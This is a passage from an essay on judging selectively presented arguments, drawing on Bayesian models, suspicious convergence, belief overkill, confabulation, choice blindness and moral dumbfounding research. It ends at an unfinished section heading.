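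A listener can infer less from an advocate with many arguments than from a seller with one number, because the listener doesn't know how many arguments exist. *Strategic Argumentation* (Dziuda, 2006) analyzes an adviser who knows all the arguments for two options, Left and Right, but cannot prove that a report includes them all. An honest adviser reports every argument. An adviser biased toward Right reports all the arguments for Right and some for Left, because an honest adviser would rarely have arguments for only one option.

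The admitted drawbacks make the biased adviser look honest, but Dziuda shows that the listener should give no weight to their number, because it contains no information about how many others the adviser is hiding. The number of arguments for Right is what matters. According to the published version, *Strategic argumentation* (2011), a biased adviser persuades only by presenting enough of them. If the adviser might favor either side, the listener should ignore a short report, because it doesn't show which kind of argument is missing.

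A listener can even do better by consulting an adviser who knows less. The listener has a clearer idea of how many arguments such an adviser would have come across, and so can more easily tell when some are missing. This matters most when the adviser is probably biased. In Dziuda's model, another argument for Right never makes Right look worse, partly because she assumes that, other things equal, more arguments for an option mean a better option. That assumption can fail when advocates differ in how long they search, as the table showed.

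### Two ways to count arguments

The philosopher Ted Poston asked Pruss how to calculate the combined force of many arguments for the existence of God. Before doing this calculation, we have to explain how discovering a valid argument can change a probability at all. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. If an argument is valid, that is a necessary truth, and probability theory gives necessary truths a probability of 1 from the start. An ideal reasoner would therefore learn nothing from the discovery. By that standard, mathematicians should have been certain of Fermat's last theorem before Andrew Wiles proved it.

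Pruss first suggested updating on the fact that the premises *seem* true, which isn't a necessary truth. His later model, which doubles the odds for each argument, avoids the puzzle by starting with a person who hasn't noticed any logical connections and so thinks the premise could be true and the conclusion false. Discovering the argument rules that out. The model describes better than the ideal does how real people learn from arguments, but only by treating a logical discovery like any other new information.

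Poston preferred an urn model and later published a chapter on the subject, *The Argument from (A) to (Y)* (Poston 2018). Urn models treat finding an argument as an event that is more likely in some circumstances than in others, so the puzzle about necessary truths doesn't arise. For example, one urn might hold six white balls and four black ones, and another four white and six black. Someone picks one of the urns and repeatedly draws a ball from it, putting the ball back each time. Each white ball multiplies the odds that it is the first urn by 1.5, so 24 in a row would multiply them by almost 17,000.

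Draws from an urn can mislead if the person drawing quietly puts the black balls back and shows only the white ones, because both urns will then yield two dozen white balls before long. Pruss's model doesn't account for this kind of selection, because it starts from the arguments someone has already found, however they were found.

The omission matters more when the arguments are weak. Pruss calculates that if the conclusion starts at 50%, eight independent arguments whose premises are each 20% probable outweigh one opposing argument whose premise is 80% probable. Twenty-one of them would make the conclusion more than 95% probable. A reader asked whether 21 arguments would then be enough to cast doubt on the common descent of all living things, began listing them in the comments, and reached seven. Pruss replied that several of them relied on the same assumption, a necessary being, and that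 one would also have to list the arguments on the other side. Both replies are correct, but the speed of the list is a third reason for doubt, because anyone who can produce seven arguments in an afternoon could probably have produced seven for a false conclusion too.

### Many weak arguments or one strong one

People who must decide without proof disagree about whether to look for one strong argument or collect many weak ones. Take the claim that studying a quantitative subject at university raises earnings. Graduates in these subjects earn more, many well-paid jobs require mathematics, employers may take a hard degree as a sign of intelligence, and most people believe the claim. None of these arguments is very convincing by itself. The higher earnings, for example, might only reflect who chooses such subjects.

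Those who favor many weak arguments reply that the objections are separate too, and that all of them would have to succeed. If each of six arguments has an even chance of surviving its objections, all six fail less than 2% of the time. Someone who relies on one elaborate argument may have to start again whenever a new fact undermines part of it.

Critics doubt that the arguments are ever that independent. An investor might like a company because its industry is growing, colleagues are enthusiastic, talented people are joining, and the business plan looks good. A bubble could explain all four. Critics also object that weak arguments are easy to find for any position, while strong ones are rare.

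A numerical example shows how much this second objection matters. Suppose each attempt to find a strong argument succeeds 1% of the time if the conclusion is true and 0.01% of the time if it is false. One success on the first attempt has a likelihood ratio of 100. If the advocate made up to a hundred attempts and reports only the success, the ratio is still 64. In the earlier model, a hidden search of just fifty tries reduced the ratio of three weak arguments almost to 1. A strong argument can remain good evidence after a long search because people so rarely find one for a false conclusion, but after 10,000 attempts the ratio would fall to 1.6.

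A list that contains only weak arguments is also a reason for suspicion, since an advocate who had a strong one would have used it. This is another example of faint praise, and it applies only if strong arguments should exist. For many questions about careers or investments, nobody expects strong arguments.

Defenders of the many-arguments approach accept part of the criticism. They recommend listing the weak arguments on both sides and comparing them, rather than picking a side and collecting support for it. An even better method is to ask what the world would look like if the claim were true, write down four to eight separate predictions, and only then check them. The total number of predictions is then known and the failures can be counted, as in the model with ten arguments. The predictions still need to be ones that would probably fail if the claim were false.

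### Using the same arguments twice

Even a fair list of arguments can mislead someone who counts it more than once. In *One Argument Against An Army*, Yudkowsky imagines that meteors have struck the cities of Freedonia. Its citizens suspect neighboring Sylvania because the meteors landed near the Sylvanian border, there was odd trading on Sylvania's stock market beforehand, and Sylvania's ambassador muttered about heavenly vengeance. Someone objects that Sylvania makes billions from trade with Freedonia. A citizen repeats the three arguments, notes that they outnumber the objection three to one, and remains convinced. Someone else objects that Sylvania has no space program. The citizen repeats the same three arguments, counts three to one again, and becomes more confident than before.

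Suppose the odds of Sylvania's guilt start even, each argument for guilt doubles them, and each objection halves them. The three arguments make guilt 89% probable. The first objection should lower this to 80%, the second to 67%, the third to 50%, and the fourth to 33%. But if the citizen counts the three arguments again after each objection, each objection and recount together multiply the odds by 4. After four rounds, the citizen thinks the odds of guilt are 2,048 to 1, when they should be 1 to 2.

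The mistake is easy to make because each comparison seems fair. Three arguments outweigh one, and after the first two objections it is still reasonable to think Sylvania guilty. But each objection should have lowered the citizen's confidence, and instead it raised it. A citizen who kept a list of everything on both sides would have noticed, when the fourth objection arrived, that the objections now outnumbered the arguments.

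### Arguments one cannot evaluate

So far, we have assumed that an argument that looks good is at least slightly more likely to appear if its conclusion is true. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, doubts that this holds for most people on most difficult subjects. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, he recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes. The book seemed obviously correct to him, then the rebuttals did, then the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other unorthodox historians, who seemed just as convincing but explained Noah's flood in ways that could not all be true.

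Alexander concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in this field. If a false argument sounds as convincing as a true one, its likelihood ratio is 1, and he thinks one should then keep one's previous opinion. He therefore accepted what professors of archaeology believe. In the model of ten arguments, a likelihood ratio of 1 corresponds to replacing 0.3 and 0.2 with two equal numbers, so the count of successes and failures is no longer evidence either way.

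This is a sound inference from a premise one can check. If five incompatible theories all seem proven, at least four convincing arguments are wrong, which is direct evidence about one's own judgment. Someone who has never run such a test has less reason to ignore arguments, and might just be protecting a favorite belief. Alexander himself trusts his reasoning on most questions and reserves this policy for unfamiliar fields full of deceptive arguments. He also admits that if everyone followed it, nobody would discover that a basic and widely accepted belief was false.

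The policy also leaves open which previous opinion to keep. Alexander's choice makes sense only if archaeologists are better than he is at judging these arguments, so he is still relying on arguments that other people have evaluated for him.

### When a one-sided search is still worth something

Scientists often publish robustness checks, in which they repeat an analysis with different data or assumptions to show that the result doesn't depend on one choice. Dziuda remarks that the author of an academic article will not invent results but can present them selectively. Robustness checks give authors many opportunities to do this, because they usually pick the checks themselves.

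Suppose there are twenty reasonable checks, and each one supports the result 90% of the time if the result is real and 50% of the time if it is not, independently of the others. A paper reports five, all favorable. If the authors chose those five before running any checks, the five have a combined likelihood ratio of about 19. If the authors ran all twenty and chose five that worked, the paper could be identical, but the ratio would be about 1.01, because even a spurious result would pass at least five checks more than 99% of the time.

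Readers can recover most of the lost evidence if they find out how the authors chose the checks. The authors might publish a list of checks in advance, report all twenty results, or let a skeptical referee choose the five. A skeptic will pick the checks most likely to fail if the result is wrong, an advantage that the model leaves out. Schupbach's account of robustness likewise recommends a test that could rule out a rival explanation.

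Sometimes we don't need to know anything about the search. A mathematician might try a thousand approaches to a theorem and publish only the one that worked, but if the proof is valid, the 999 failures are irrelevant. A false statement has no valid proof, so no amount of searching would find one. Similarly, someone might look through a million cases for a counterexample to a general rule, and a single real one is enough to refute it.

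An argument that someone went looking for can be strong evidence if it would be hard to find if the conclusion were false. A defense lawyer looks only for evidence of innocence, but a recording of the defendant in another city at the time of the crime is still very strong evidence, since few guilty people could supply one. The lawyer's motives give the jury good reason to check carefully that the recording is genuine, but if it is, it matters little how many other cameras the lawyer tried first. Almost any defendant with enough friends could find ten character witnesses, though, so to weigh their testimony the jury would need to know how many people the lawyer asked.

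## When one option comes out best on every count

Arguments about what to do often appeal to several values, such as cost, safety and fairness, and sometimes one choice seems best on all of them. Lewis (2016) gives an invented example in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*. Oliver argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. Eleanor replies that she mainly wants to improve human welfare, and Oliver answers that donating to the opera is best for that too.

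Both claims could be true, but the best way to reach one goal is usually not the best way to reach another. Eleanor may therefore suspect that Oliver's enthusiasm for opera came before his arguments for it. Lewis wrote the essay for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time, and he thought many of them argued like Oliver.

### How often the same option should win

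Suppose there are *N* options, and how well an option serves one goal is unrelated to how well it serves another. The option that is best for the arts has a 1/*N* chance of also being best for welfare. With ten options and four unrelated goals, the chance that one option is best for all four is 1 in 1,000.

Most goals are related to some extent. If there are two options, and their scores are normally distributed with a correlation of *r* between the goals, the same option wins on both with probability

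1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

More options make a double win less likely:

| Options | Unrelated goals | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 86% |
| 3 | 33% | 53% | 79% |
| 10 | 10% | 29% | 64% |

Even when two goals have a lot in common, the best option for one has many close rivals, and one of those rivals will probably do better on whatever else matters for the other goal. Trade-offs, which the table leaves out, can make it even rarer for one option to be best for both. For example, people who run fast also tend to throw far, but elite runners train for running at the expense of throwing.

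Lewis lists three things that make a double win less surprising. One is having few options. If the only alternative to the opera were punching people in the face, the opera would be best for almost everything. Another is a strong correlation between the two goals, as between running 100 meters and running 200. The last is a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few options are enormously better than the rest. For example, suppose an option's score for each goal is its general quality multiplied by a separate number between 1 and 2. Suppose also that doubling any level of quality halves the number of options above it. Half the time, the option with the highest quality has more than twice the quality of the next, so it must win on both goals. The chance of a double win is therefore at least 50%, even with a million options. With normally distributed scores, the chance would fall toward zero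 as the number of options grew, unless the correlation was perfect.

Oliver's bias makes his claim weaker evidence that the opera is best for welfare, but doesn't make it evidence against the opera. Lewis likewise warns that Oliver could be biased and right. With ten options and a correlation of 0.5, the best option for the arts has a 29% chance of being best for welfare. Suppose half of the opera's supporters would call it best for welfare whatever the facts, and the other half would say so only if it were true. Oliver's claim then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and should raise Eleanor's probability to 45%. If nine in ten would say it regardless, her probability should rise only to 31%.

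### Beliefs that line up behind a decision

The political scientist Robert Jervis described a similar pattern among people who argue about foreign policy. *Belief-Overkill in Political Judgments* (Baron, 2009) quotes Jervis's 1976 example of a proposed ban on nuclear tests. Supporters of the ban believed that testing was a serious medical danger, would not lead to much better weapons, and caused international tension. Opponents usually believed the opposite on all three points. Jervis saw no reason for these beliefs to go together, since the health risks of testing have nothing to do with its military value. Baron calls this tendency to make every argument fit a favored conclusion *belief overkill*, a term he credits to Jervis.

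Some of this could happen without any bias. Suppose people judge the three questions separately, are equally likely to favor either policy on each, and then support the policy they favored on at least two. Three quarters of each camp would agree with their own side on any given question, and a quarter would agree with it on all three. But across the whole population, people's views on health would be uncorrelated with their views on weapons. If those views are correlated, something else must link them, though it could be a newspaper or party that people trust on both subjects.

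Baron found a change of this kind in American surveys. In 1972, opposition to abortion was almost uncorrelated with conservative answers to a question about jobs (−0.03), but by 2004 the correlation was 0.12. He suggests that voters who joined the Republicans because of abortion then adopted the party's economic views. If people had switched parties without changing their minds, the correlation would not have changed. But the surveys don't show whether the new Republicans were avoiding an uncomfortable conflict or found the party's economic arguments convincing.

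Baron's experiment used imaginary candidates, so participants had no earlier loyalty to them. Just after the 2004 election, 171 people each compared 36 pairs of candidates. In each pair, one candidate was conservative on a moral issue such as abortion and liberal on another issue such as taxes, and the other was the reverse. Participants said which candidate they preferred and which one each issue favored. Baron measured their attitude to an issue from their answers about it on other pages.

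A one-point difference in attitude to the moral issue shifted the judgment of the other issue by 0.09 points on a five-point scale. The effect in the other direction was only 0.01 and narrowly missed significance. People reversed their usual judgment of an issue in fewer than 6% of cases. When they strongly favored a candidate, 83% of these reversals helped that candidate. This is good evidence that belief overkill exists, but the average effect was small, and Baron notes that many participants didn't show it.

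Small distortions could still matter when the stakes are high. Jervis later wrote that a country is especially likely to attack if it thinks it can win now, expects little from diplomacy, and believes its military position will get worse. These three estimates are logically independent, but he warned that they may be psychologically linked. A review on The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes his view that this kind of consistency often leads to policies that pursue too many objectives and achieve none.

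### Judged risk and judged benefit

People who think a technology is very beneficial tend to think it is not very risky. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) tested whether a general feeling about something could produce this link. In reality, risk and benefit probably go together, because societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless. Suppose half of all possible activities are useful and half are safe, independently of each other, and a society bans those that are neither. All the remaining dangerous activities are useful, but only half of the safe ones are.

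In one experiment, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants. About half of them had only 5.2 seconds for each rating. The correlations between judged risk and judged benefit, calculated across participants for each item, averaged −0.37 with the time limit and −0.12 without it.

In the second experiment, 219 American students rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a passage about only the risks or only the benefits of each, and then rated them again. After reading that nuclear power had a good safety record, students lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.5 to 6.6 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their rating of its benefits from 5.3 to 6.0, although the passage did not discuss benefits.

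The individual results were less consistent. The passages moved the targeted rating in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved in the predicted direction in 45% of cases, moved the opposite way in 23%, and otherwise stayed the same.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. They found the same link, except that people who read that a technology had few benefits did not judge it riskier. They point out that neither study shows that feelings cause the link. People might, for example, take "risky" to mean "bad". Whatever the cause, someone who calls a technology both safe and useful may have made one judgment rather than two, so the second claim adds less than it seems to.

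### Twenty-seven reasons for a war

Devon Largio, a student at the University of Illinois, counted the reasons that American politicians and journalists gave for invading Iraq. Her 2004 thesis, which AG Friedensforschung's *Begründungen für den Irakkrieg* reprints in part, covers three periods between the attacks of September 11, 2001 and October 11, 2002, when Congress authorized the war. She found 27 reasons, 23 of which came from the Bush administration. Eleven of the 27 first appeared in the final period, the month before the vote.

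The best-known reasons were the war on terror, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, the lack of weapons inspections, and the removal of Saddam Hussein, whom officials also called evil. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Bush administration has used 27 rationales for war in Iraq, study says* mentions much less prominent reasons, including Senator Joe Lieberman's, that Saddam "hates us", and the adviser Richard Perle's, that the United States could make an example of Iraq.

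The number 27 overstates how many separate arguments there were. Stopping the spread of weapons and disarming Iraq both depended largely on Iraq having such weapons or being close to getting them, and Largio noted in 2004 that nobody had found any. Freeing Iraqis from a dictator did not depend on weapons, so that reason was unaffected.

The number of reasons also doesn't show that officials believed the war was best on every count, because Largio collected the reasons from many speakers and did not count the costs they admitted. We would expect a government that had already decided on war to give a long list of reasons whether or not the war was a good idea, so the list's length is little evidence of whether it was. The length doesn't show what the decision was based on either. Two decades later, Stieb (2023) described scholars as still divided over whether the war's purpose was to make the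 United States more secure or to preserve its dominance.

### Innocent explanations

*Swimming in Reasons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the phrase "for many reasons" as a warning sign. If reasons for and against an action were equally strong and equally common, ten reasons would all favor it only one time in 1,024. A commenter objected that the reasons aren't independent, because good actions have more advantages than bad ones. Suppose an action is equally likely to be good or bad, and each consideration favors a good action 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. Ten considerations would then all favor the action about 5% of the time, and when they did, the action would almost certainly be good, provided that nobody chose which considerations to mention.

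The advantages may also have a *common cause*. In the post's example, a candidate for a public relations job smashes furniture, howls at the moon and strangles kittens. An employer could list a hundred reasons not to hire him, but his being "nuts" explains them all. We can test this kind of explanation by asking which advantages the cause would produce. One of Lewis's examples of a suspicious claim is that a vegan diet is best for animals, the environment, health and taste. One reader answered that animals evolved to survive rather than to be eaten. They use much of their food for moving and thinking, so raising them for meat takes more land and water than growing plants, and they suffer. This explains why a vegan diet would be good for both animals and the environment, but not why it would be the healthiest or the tastiest.

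Sometimes people have already *screened* the options. This explains why a screened option beats unscreened ones, but not why it beats others that passed the same screening. A brilliant general's battle plan would beat a fool's in many ways, and people design and choose cars to have many good features. But as another commenter pointed out, a car should be compared with similarly well-designed cars, and designers eventually have to compromise. Screening can even create trade-offs, as in the society that banned activities that were neither safe nor useful. If one car is cheaper, safer, faster and roomier than every other car on the market, the safety tests they all passed don't explain why.

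Honest advocates may also give different reasons to different audiences. In a comment on *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, the head of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, said that others often expected her to defend fighting poverty as the most effective cause, including as a way to improve the far future. She was very unsure which cause was most effective. Speaking to different audiences can explain why an advocate gives many reasons for an option, but not why they would sincerely believe it is best on every count. Asking what the option is worst at would help show whether they believe that, although she also warned that people who keep defending one position may come to believe it.

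### Testing for suspicious convergence

Lewis suggests checking whether a new consideration changes what a person recommends. Suppose a supporter of an animal charity becomes convinced that the far future matters most, and then concludes that animal charities are the best way to improve it. They should now prefer the animal charities with the greatest effect on the far future, which will often not be the ones that help the most animals today. Lewis observed that the recommendations usually stayed the same. Similarly, if Oliver really values opera for its effect on welfare, he should be willing to fund a different opera company.

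Another of his tests compares people who learned about the options in different orders. If people who knew the opera first usually end up thinking it best for welfare, and people who first studied welfare usually don't, one of the groups is probably biased. This test works better than counting how many people change their minds in each direction. Far more people have heard of global poverty charities than of work on the far future, so most people who change their minds will move from poverty to the far future, even if the arguments for the far future are no better.

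Some readers applied Lewis's argument to their own community. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* noted that Eliezer Yudkowsky had created the site partly to persuade people to fund research on safe AI, and that much of the reasoning there seemed to reach that conclusion wherever it started. The commenter didn't necessarily disagree with the conclusion, and another reader added that "suspicious" does not mean "wrong".

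A more critical reader thought people give the essay too much weight, because good outcomes tend to cluster. For example, some of the best climate charities also seem to be among the best at reducing air pollution. Another reader replied that the best options for the two goals still differ. By this reader's figures, replacing coal with gas cuts air pollution by a factor of 15 but carbon emissions by only a factor of 2, and removing sulfur from diesel fuel greatly reduces air pollution but has little climate benefit.

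The critic agreed that the best option for one goal is unlikely to be the best for another, but argued that it is often still very good, and that this matters when direct evidence about the other goal is poor. Lewis makes the same allowance. With ten options and a correlation of 0.5 between how well they serve the two goals, the winner on one goal has a 29% chance of being best for the other, while the remaining nine average about 8% each. If we know nothing else, the winner is therefore the best guess for the other goal, even though some other option is probably better.

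Whether to rely on that guess depends on how good the direct evidence is. If we choose the top scorer among ten options on a measure that correlates at 0.5 with what we want, we get an option 0.77 standard deviations above average. If we choose by direct estimates that correlate at only 0.2 with the truth, we get an option only 0.31 standard deviations above average. Someone who knew that little about how to improve the far future could reasonably support the best poverty charity instead, but would have no reason to be confident that it was the best choice for both goals.

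## How people produce reasons after the fact

Oliver may honestly believe that he chose the opera for its effect on human welfare. People often reach a judgment because of something like a feeling, a habit or loyalty to a group, and then find reasons that they or their listeners will accept. This is called *post-hoc rationalization*. If they sincerely but wrongly give those reasons as the real ones, their account is a *confabulation*. Unlike a salesman, who usually knows that he is making a case, someone who confabulates doesn't know it, so asking how they reached their conclusion may only produce the same reasons again.

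### Stockings and detergent

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the interviewers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and any reason that cited better quality had to be wrong. When the interviewers suggested that position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

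In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The expected answer was Tide. On average, such cues doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. Almost all the students could still recall the word pairs, but they hardly ever gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. Some of them may have been right. If the cues doubled the number of people who gave an answer, about half of those people would have given it anyway, but their explanations don't show which ones.

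Some people even reversed cause and effect. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and behaved either warmly or coldly. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, while most who saw the warm version found them attractive. Students in the cold group insisted that these features had made them dislike him, and denied that disliking him had affected how they judged the features.

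Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own reactions by asking what would plausibly cause them, much as they would explain a stranger's. In a study that supports this, people read a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Readers who hadn't seen the description predicted much the same effect. On this theory, people explain their reactions correctly when the real cause is obvious and plausible, even if they never observe it causing the reaction.

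The studies have limits, some of which Nisbett and Wilson pointed out. They looked for situations where people would be wrong about themselves, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no better. Shoppers may also have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. And each shopper saw the stockings only once, while the effect of position shows up only across many shoppers' choices.

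*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that skeptics about introspection have confused a mental process with its causes. A shopper may know that she compared four pairs and liked the last one best without knowing what made it seem best. This is a fair defense of introspection, but it doesn't help a listener who wants to know whether the stated reasons produced the choice.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

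*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which people gave reasons for their choices that could not have been the real ones. The experimenter showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces, asked which face was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation. In three of the fifteen rounds, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

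People noticed the switch immediately in only 13% of the 354 switched rounds. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed, the figure was at most 26%. Johansson and colleagues called this failure to notice *choice blindness*. Many people praised the face in their hand, and some mentioned features that only that face had. Someone who had picked a blond woman but was holding a photo of a dark-haired one might say that he liked her dark hair. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice.

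Raters who didn't know which explanations were for switched photographs found no difference between the two groups in emotion, detail or confidence. The explanations didn't differ reliably in length either. For a listener who hears only the explanation, these features therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Some explanations of genuine choices may still have been accurate, and people who had to explain a switched photograph may have given the same kinds of reasons.

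Later work has cast doubt on whether people really miss the switch. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), 41 people chose between color photographs on a computer, which showed them the wrong picture eight times. They pointed out 56% of these switches. After the experimenters revealed the trick, participants also identified 83% of the switches they had let pass, and their pupils had widened during those rounds. Of the ten people who had said nothing throughout, nine explained that they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight said they had knowingly made up reasons for the picture on the screen, so they weren't confabulating.

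The evidence was weaker in a second experiment that used faces. Its 23 participants later identified only 29% of the switches they hadn't reported. A person who has just been told about the trick can also work out which pictures were wrong by remembering which ones they preferred, even if they noticed nothing at the time. The participants' pupils widened at unreported switches, but that could happen without awareness.

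Trust in the experimenter also affects whether people report a switch. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) interrupted a computer version of the experiment with a fake error message and sent in an actor to fix it. At the next switch, 44% of participants reported being shown the wrong face if the actor had seemed incompetent, compared with 11% if he had seemed competent. By the last switch, the difference was no longer significant. Some of the original participants may therefore have doubted their own memory or been reluctant to accuse the experimenter. People can easily produce reasons for a choice they didn't make, whether or not they notice the switch.

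### Political opinions that changed hands

The same trick works with opinions, although it has less effect on votes. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues asked 113 people during Sweden's 2010 election to rate their agreement with twelve policies that divided the left from the right. An experimenter secretly replaced about seven of each person's answers so that the total favored the side that person opposed. Participants then had to explain some of the altered answers. They corrected only 22% of these, usually saying they had misread the question, and often gave well-informed arguments for the rest. Of the participants, 92% accepted a total that put them on the other side.

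Hall and colleagues reported that 48% of participants were willing to consider changing sides. That figure includes 12% who were undecided both before and after, so the experiment moved about 35% into a different category. Only 10% switched firmly from one side to the other.

Before Argentina's 2015 presidential election, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues tried a similar trick on 56 people in Buenos Aires, secretly changing some of their answers and then asking them to explain those answers (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 2017). Participants detected 40% of the altered answers they had to explain, but nobody who had named a candidate changed their mind. In an online version that 3,106 people completed, 5% of those with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

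We would expect this if loyalty came first and the policy arguments were rationalizations. In Sweden, about half of those who resisted the altered total cited their ideology or how they had voted before. But the Argentine voters' explanation was that the questions had missed what mattered to them. This is plausible, since the main Argentine parties don't divide neatly into left and right. A voter who keeps supporting a candidate after losing twelve arguments may have had another reason that the questions didn't cover.

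### Wrong, but unable to say why

Jonathan Haidt, a moral psychologist, made a similar argument about moral judgments with a story about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Haidt (2001), *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, reports that most people immediately say this was wrong and then look for a reason. They mention the risks of inbreeding until they remember the contraception, and then emotional harm, which the story rules out. Many end up saying they can't explain why but just know it is wrong. Haidt calls this *moral dumbfounding*.

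The data came from Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), *Moral dumbfounding*. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the students also heard a story about cannibalism and were offered juice that had touched a sterilized cockroach. For contrast, they discussed whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife, a dilemma Haidt expected them to reason about. At first, 20% said the siblings' behavior was acceptable. This rose to 32% after an interviewer argued against every objection, so most people kept their judgment. In 2018, *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* noted that this was still the only study to provide direct evidence for dumbfounding.

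Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, thought the interviewer had overruled the students' reasons rather than refuted them. They found that people generally did not believe the siblings' actions were harmless, despite being told that nobody was harmed. A persistent interviewer could still make them look dumbfounded, but they later took back their admissions that they had no reasons. When the researchers excluded people who expected harm or thought incest wrong regardless of its effects, 14 remained, and only three of them disapproved. The researchers put the true rate of dumbfounding at about zero.

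The estimated rate of dumbfounding depends on what counts as a reason. Someone who says that sex between siblings is wrong because one shouldn't have sex with a sibling states a rule without explaining it. Dumbfounding is almost impossible if such rules count as reasons, but if they don't, the rate is above zero, though probably well below the 68% implied by the original figures, because many participants were thinking of real risks.

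People may also struggle to give reasons because they have had little practice. According to *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, people learn that taboo acts are wrong without ever discussing why. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Scottish parliamentary committee that took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalize incest between consenting adults. People brought up this way would struggle to defend the taboo whether or not there were good reasons for it.

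In *Reasons Probably Won't Change Your Mind* (2018), Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues gave people ordinary moral dilemmas with two options. After choosing, they read reasons for their choice, reasons against it, or both. Opposing reasons changed more minds than supporting ones, but the difference was small, and most people kept their original choice whatever they read. The first decision predicted the final one much better than the reasons did. People also rated reasons for their own choice more favorably than reasons for the other.

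None of this has to be irrational. Someone who is 95% sure of a choice and then hears opposing arguments with a combined likelihood ratio of 4 should become 83% sure and keep the choice. The biased ratings are more suspicious, but people may have chosen as they did because they already found those reasons stronger. To show that the choice caused the ratings, an experiment would have to change the choice without changing the person, which is the purpose of the conjuring trick.

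### Three theories of what the reasons are for

Haidt's explanation, *social intuitionism*, is that a quick feeling usually causes a moral judgment and that reasoning comes later, when someone has to justify the judgment to others. The person then reasons like a lawyer building a case rather than a judge looking for the truth. Haidt allows that people can sometimes reason their way to a new judgment, and that their arguments can change other people's feelings. He also stresses that the theory describes how people judge, not how they should.

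People who think life begins at conception usually oppose abortion, and earlier psychologists concluded that the belief caused the opposition. Haidt points out that the opposition could have caused the belief. Belief overkill would produce the same correlation, so the correlation can't show that Haidt is right. Other evidence is mixed. Haidt cites studies of taboo acts in which people's emotional reactions predicted their judgments better than their claims about harm did. But Royzman and colleagues cite an earlier study of their own in which condemnation of the siblings depended on how much harm people expected and was unrelated to how easily they felt disgust.

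In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed the *argumentative theory*, which holds that reasoning evolved to help people persuade others and judge the arguments others give them. Someone who wants to persuade has little use for arguments against their own view, so we should expect speakers to look mainly for arguments that support it. Listeners should be more demanding, because they risk being misled.

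Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested this prediction in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, again with a hidden switch. People solved logic problems and wrote down their arguments, then judged arguments presented as other people's, one of which was their own. Among those who didn't recognize it, more than half rejected it, and they were more likely to reject it if it was wrong. People can therefore spot flaws in their own arguments, but they often don't look for them until the argument seems to come from someone else.

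In both theories, people start from a conclusion and work back to the reasons. Fiery Cushman, in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020), asked why people would *believe* those reasons. Much of our behavior comes from habits, instincts and social norms, which can contain useful information that we have never put into words. Suppose traffic jams gradually put a woman off the main road, and she has driven home by the back road for years. When asked why, she says that the back road is quicker. She didn't calculate this before setting out, so her answer is a fiction about how she decided. But the back road probably is quicker, and she can now use that belief to advise a visitor. Cushman calls rationalization a useful fiction because it turns information hidden in behavior into beliefs that can guide later reasoning.

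How well this works depends on what produced the behavior. The driver's habit contains information about traffic. But a preference for the stockings on the right has nothing to do with their quality, so anyone who concludes from it that they are better made has learned something false. Switched choices are worse, because the experimenter made them. *Depolarizing American voters* suggests that people who see altered versions of their survey answers infer reasons for them as if interpreting their own behavior. This is the process Cushman describes, but it starts from false information.

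In replies printed in the same journal as Cushman's article, Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel objected that people rationalize opinions more often than past actions, and that Cushman had overlooked the damage this does. Jake Quilty-Dunn argued that rationalization mainly protects people's self-image as competent and moral, which helps keep them motivated but gives their reasons no particular connection to the truth. Kyle Stanford, Ashley Thomas and Barbara Sarnecka suggested that it makes people more predictable, and therefore more attractive as partners, even when it makes their beliefs less accurate.

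These purposes can coexist. If Cushman is right about a particular case, reasons invented afterwards may still point to something true, but if Quilty-Dunn is right, a listener learns mostly how the speaker would like to appear.

### Can a listener tell the difference?

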